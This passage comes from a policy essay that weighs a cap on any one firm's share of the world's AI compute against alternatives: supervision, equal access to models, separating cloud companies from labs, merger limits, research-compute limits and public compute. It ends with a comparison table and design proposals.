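Large AI firms have a cost advantage that a cap would partly remove. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe three kinds of cost. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each application, and a low cost each time someone uses it. If *F* is the fixed cost, *q* the amount of use and *v* the cost per use, the average cost is:

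*F*/*q* + *v*

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $2 to run for every million tokens. If customers use 5,000 trillion tokens over the model's life, training adds $1 per million and the average cost is $3. With half as much use, training adds $2 and the average cost is $4. A cap that halved the firm's sales would therefore raise its average cost by a third.

The price could still fall, even though two firms would together spend $10 billion on training instead of the $5 billion one firm would have spent. If the firm had been charging $6 because customers had no good alternative, a rival with the other half of the chips might bring the price down to $5.

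Serving customers has its own economies of scale. A chip works more efficiently when it handles many requests together, and a firm with many customers needs proportionately less spare capacity because their demand rarely peaks at the same time. If each customer's demand varies independently, four times as many customers require only about twice the spare capacity. A firm that already has a million chips probably has little left to gain from these effects by growing further.

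Economies of scale in training are harder to exhaust. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold a year. As a competitive model becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. They call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. A larger market can support more developers, and they say it is unclear whether the market or training costs will grow faster.

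Suppose AI labs together earn $60 billion a year before training costs, and each lab must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support six labs. If earnings double and that cost triples each year, the market can support four labs after one year and two after two years. A cap could stop either remaining lab from holding more than 20% of the world's chips, but it could not make a third lab profitable. The other chips would go to firms that used them for something other than frontier AI.

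A 10% cap would still allow very large training runs. At the end of 2025, a firm at that limit could have run half its chips for 90 days, at a fifth of their rated speed, and done about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, which is more than Aguirre would allow for any model.

A cap's effect on prices depends on why margins are high. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Patel's figures imply that Anthropic has since earned three to five times what its compute costs. If weak competition explains the margin, giving rivals more chips should lower prices. If the margin is high because there are too few chips to meet demand for the best model, a cap would make that model scarcer and more expensive until rivals caught up.

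A cap on the labs could make chips cheaper for buyers outside the industry, such as universities and hospitals, because Patel expects compute prices to rise if the labs outbid everyone else. The benefit would shrink if lower prices led manufacturers to make fewer chips. Total supply probably matters more to customers than who holds it, as it did with spectrum.

### Would a cap slow research?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested how many past advances researchers could have made under a limit on compute. Barnett studied 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training, that contributed to Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the speed of the hardware and the total operations used in the original paper's experiments. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind most language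 models, trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, though researchers might still need many chips to test them.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fitted under different compute limits. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them. So would a limit equal to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

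These limits are far stricter than any share cap. A firm with a tenth of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025 had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s, which is 200,000 times as much as eight H100s. The hardware behind a typical innovation is roughly doubling each year, but at that pace the median would still be only about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A firm with 1.6 million could run 1,600 projects of that size at once. A share cap would reduce the number of experiments a firm could run, but very few experiments would be too large to run under it.

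The study probably understates how much computing power research takes. It counts published experiments but not the failed ones that came before them, and it often leaves out later tests of whether an idea works in larger models. It also doesn't cover research at closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or reinforcement learning and other training done after the main stage. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully.

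If these results carry over to frontier labs, a share cap would prevent few discoveries, but a capped firm could also keep finding ways to get more work from each chip. There would be some wasteful duplication of research. Korinek and Vipra note that labs used to publish their methods fairly freely and now share much less, so several smaller labs might pay for the same experiment.

### Would a cap protect the leaders?

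In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted the same rules to apply to every company at once, because a company that slowed down alone might fall behind less cautious rivals.

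Critics objected that such rules would help the leading companies, a complaint the AI Daily Brief newsletter describes as incumbents "pulling up the ladder behind them". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it outrageous for America's two leading labs to ask for limits on the whole sector. The argument continued into the autumn over antitrust laws. Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these laws might prevent a coordinated pause. In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

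The objection is strong against a uniform limit on growth. Suppose a leader has 1 million chips and a challenger has 100,000. If the leader doubles its stock every year and the challenger quadruples its stock, the challenger catches up in a little over three years. Under a law that limits each firm's growth to 50% a year, the leader can stay ten times as large indefinitely.

A share cap would restrict the leader first and let the challenger keep growing. It could still protect established firms in some circumstances:

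- **Permanent exemptions.** If Google could keep 25% of the world's chips while everyone else had to stop at 20%, no rival could overtake it.
- **Advantages other than compute.** A start-up may need more chips than an established firm to make up for having no search engine or office software. Yet a 10% cap on labs' use would have bound OpenAI before Google DeepMind.
- **Weaker competition at the limit.** A firm that can't add capacity has less reason to cut prices, because it could not serve the customers it won.
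- **Paperwork.** A $20 million reporting bill would be trivial for Microsoft and could ruin a small cloud company, so firms with less than, say, 1% of compute should be exempt.

### Supervision and shared access

Closer supervision would interfere least with a firm's growth. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Jensen's 5% threshold would be one way to decide which firms count as large. Unlike a chip count, inspections could show how well a firm protects its models, who can give orders to its internal agents, and whether anyone has tested the models for hidden loyalties.

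However, supervisors have to notice a problem and be willing to act, and they might be too slow. A firm could legally have gathered half the country's compute before they found anything wrong. A size threshold, like a cap, would miss a small developer whose model ran on the army's own chips.

Shared access would address a firm's exclusive use of its best models. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes that model developers treat their customers neutrally. It cites Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent ran on an Anthropic model by default. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. Korinek and Vipra point out that OpenAI offered GPT-4 early to Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, which gave those companies an advantage over competitors. Korinek and Vipra suggest rules like those for American public utilities, which must charge similar customers the same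 price for similar service.

A rule that labs must sell access to everyone on equal terms would cover only models that are on sale. A lab could comply while using a much better model internally for months, unless the law also limited how long it could wait before selling it. Equal terms also do not guarantee equal amounts of use. If a lab ran 10 million agents for itself and sold the use of 1 million, it would still have most of the AI workforce. Access for everyone includes access for hackers, so the law would need exceptions for dangerous abilities. A lab could use those exceptions as an excuse to keep its best models to itself.

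### Separating cloud companies from labs

Google rents computing to AI labs that compete with its own. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds concentration within and across several layers of the AI industry, and its remedies include separating them. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several forms of separation, from keeping cloud companies out of the market for models to barring chip designers from investing in AI developers.

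*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) contains draft legislation that would bar a company that sells basic cloud computing from also owning AI models, AI applications or other software that depends on that computing. Once separated, the two businesses could not share staff or board members. Congress has imposed similar rules before, for example when it separated railways from coal mines in 1906.

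Separating cloud companies from AI labs can raise prices, because one company can sometimes do both jobs more cheaply. Suppose some computing costs $10 to provide. A cloud company adds 30% and charges a lab $13, and the lab adds 50% and charges its customers $19.50. A company that did both and added 50% once would charge $15. Korinek and Vipra mention this benefit of integration, but also the risk that a combined company will deny its rivals computing. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a break-up, because investors may value the separate companies more highly than the conglomerate.

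Separating AI labs from cloud companies would make it easier to cut off a lab that attempted a coup, but would not reduce a cloud company's share of the world's chips. Ramzanali's proposal also exempts computing that a company runs for itself, so Meta could keep both its lab and its data centres. Google could sell its cloud business, keep the half of its chips it uses internally, and still own about an eighth of the world's total.

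### Limits on mergers

Stricter merger rules would stop large firms from buying companies that might grow to challenge them. A study of drug companies by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, cited by the competition policy publication ProMarket, found that projects were 23.4% less likely to continue when the buyer already had an overlapping drug than when it did not. AI companies may treat purchases differently, since they often want a rival's staff more than its product, but the purchase still removes a rival.

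Firms have found ways to absorb rivals without formally merging. According to Korinek and Vipra, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in 2024 and paid $650 million to license its technology. ProMarket warns in another article that cloud companies can also reshape the market by investing in labs in return for exclusive business. Like the limits on bank takeovers, merger rules would also not cover the compute that labs rent.

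### Limits on compute for AI research

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, suggests regulating what labs do with their chips. Labs would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research with public results, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

Suppose a lab uses 3 GW to serve customers and 2 GW for research. Under this rule, it would have to use at least 3.5 GW for customers and 1.25 GW for safety, leaving at most 250 MW for other research. At Patel's figures, the safety work would cost $12.5–19 billion a year, and the extra 500 MW for customers might bring in up to $25 billion. The lab might therefore make more money at first. Its main loss would come later, because better models would arrive late or not at all.

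Because safety research can be hard to tell apart from research that improves a model's abilities, the AI Futures Project wants labs to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would then have to share the improvements with its competitors. Labs could also cheat by having a customer generate training data with their model and send it back, so the proposal would ban labs from buying such data or training on customers' data. Auditors with access to the labs' internal systems would check compliance.

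The research limit would slow a lab that was using AI to speed up its own research, but it would not limit the lab's size, so a lab with half the world's compute could comply. A cap and a research limit would work well together, because with the cap set at 20%, no lab could spend more than 1% of the world's compute on making its models more capable.

The group also suggests letting labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get each model before the lab could use it to build the next one, which would directly reduce the danger of exclusive access. Such rules have limited time to work if only the United States adopts them. The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American labs stopped completely.

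The AI Futures Project also points out that a government can't easily use a fixed percentage cap to punish a company it dislikes, because the same percentage applies to every company. Rules that rely on assessors' opinions about risk are easier to misuse in this way. This gives caps an advantage over discretionary supervision when the main fear is a president who wants to control the industry. Caps could also be abused to some extent, since officials would have to judge which firms control which chips.

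### Public compute

A government can also add capacity outside the large firms. Korinek and Vipra mention the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that supports university researchers. Ramzanali cites a proposal to create a public cloud under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry. Courts, universities and independent auditors could use such a cloud to test models and check what the labs tell them.

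A government could afford to add a modest amount of compute. One per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025 was about 160,000 H100e, which would cost $1.8–2.6 billion a year at Patel's prices. Shrinking the largest firm's share by adding compute would cost far more. To bring Google's share of the world's chips from 25% to 20% without taking any from it, a government would have had to add 5 million H100e, at $55–83 billion a year.

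If the executive branch controlled public compute, it could make a coup by a head of state easier. Dividing the compute among universities, courts and the legislature would reduce that danger, but several small clusters would be less useful for large experiments than a single big one.

### The case for leaving the market alone

Thierer objected to the slowdown petition on grounds of favouritism, and he also opposed a mandatory global scheme, which he saw as a national surrender. A domestic cap would avoid that problem but leave foreign rivals free to grow.

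Others doubt that the market needs fixing. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that competition in models, cloud computing and chips is healthy and that existing antitrust law can adapt to AI. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the best-known consumer AI company is OpenAI rather than an older technology giant, and that lasting market power has been hard to find.

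A legislature that acted on the early evidence about language models would have been responding to a lead that was about to disappear. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 had a large lead. A year later, 14 companies had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

But models spread more easily than chips, and the ownership of chips has become more concentrated since then. Competition also mostly protects customers, and it can keep prices low even while a firm gathers enough capacity to threaten a government. The sceptics are most convincing about timing, since a 20% cap on labs' use would not have restricted any lab at the end of 2025.

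### A comparison

No study has compared these rules directly, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Rule | Risk it addresses best | Cost | Ease of evasion | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share cap | One firm has far more AI capacity than anyone else | Low if loose, high if tight | Medium, through affiliates and leases | Slow; needs a new law and a register of chips |
| Supervision above a threshold | Hidden misconduct or poor security at a large firm | Low | Medium, by withholding information | Medium; needs expert staff |
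| Shared access to models | Exclusive use of the best model | Low to medium | High for models not yet on sale | Medium |
| Separating cloud from labs | A cloud company favours its own lab | Medium to high | Medium, through private data centres | Slow; break-ups take years |
| Merger limits | Large firms absorb their challengers | Low | High, through hiring and licensing deals | Fast for deals that existing law covers |
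| Limits on research compute | AI research moves too fast for safety work | High if progress slows a lot | High without auditors inside labs | Medium; a temporary pause could come sooner |
| Public compute | Nobody outside the labs can check them | About $2 billion a year for 1% of world compute | Low | Medium; depends on chip supply |

Only the share cap directly limits how much AI capacity one firm can use. Supervision would be a better first defence against a secret loyalty, and limits on research compute would do more to address misaligned AI.

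### Design choices that would improve a cap

A cap would cost least if it slowed the largest firms' growth instead of making them give up working chips. The law could bar a firm from adding capacity while it is over the limit and let its share fall as rivals grow. This would also protect a firm that went over the limit only because a rival had scrapped chips. The allowance should end after perhaps two years, when the firm would have to sell or sublet any capacity still above the cap. Otherwise it would become a permanent exemption that protects the leading firms. Buyers should be free to use the chips as they like, since restrictions on use were the most expensive part of Alaska's fishing rules.

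To prevent evasion, the law should count each chip against both its owner and its user, treat companies under common control as one, and cover all of a firm's AI compute, including what it uses for research. Firms above about 15% should need approval for large orders and leases.

Congress could charge firms for capacity above the limit instead of forbidding it. With a yearly charge of $20 million per megawatt, a firm that earned $50 million from a megawatt costing $12.5 million would still profit from keeping it, while one that earned $30 million would give it up. That would reduce the economic loss, because the most productive firm could keep growing. It would do much less to prevent a coup, since someone who expected to control the country would willingly pay the charge.

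Supervision could begin before the cap takes effect. Firms with more than 5% of compute could start reporting at once, which would give the regulator the figures it needs for a cap. Congress could set the cap at 20% in the same law but delay it until a firm first reached 15%. Labs would know the limit years in advance, and the law would impose little burden if the market stayed as divided as the sceptics expect.
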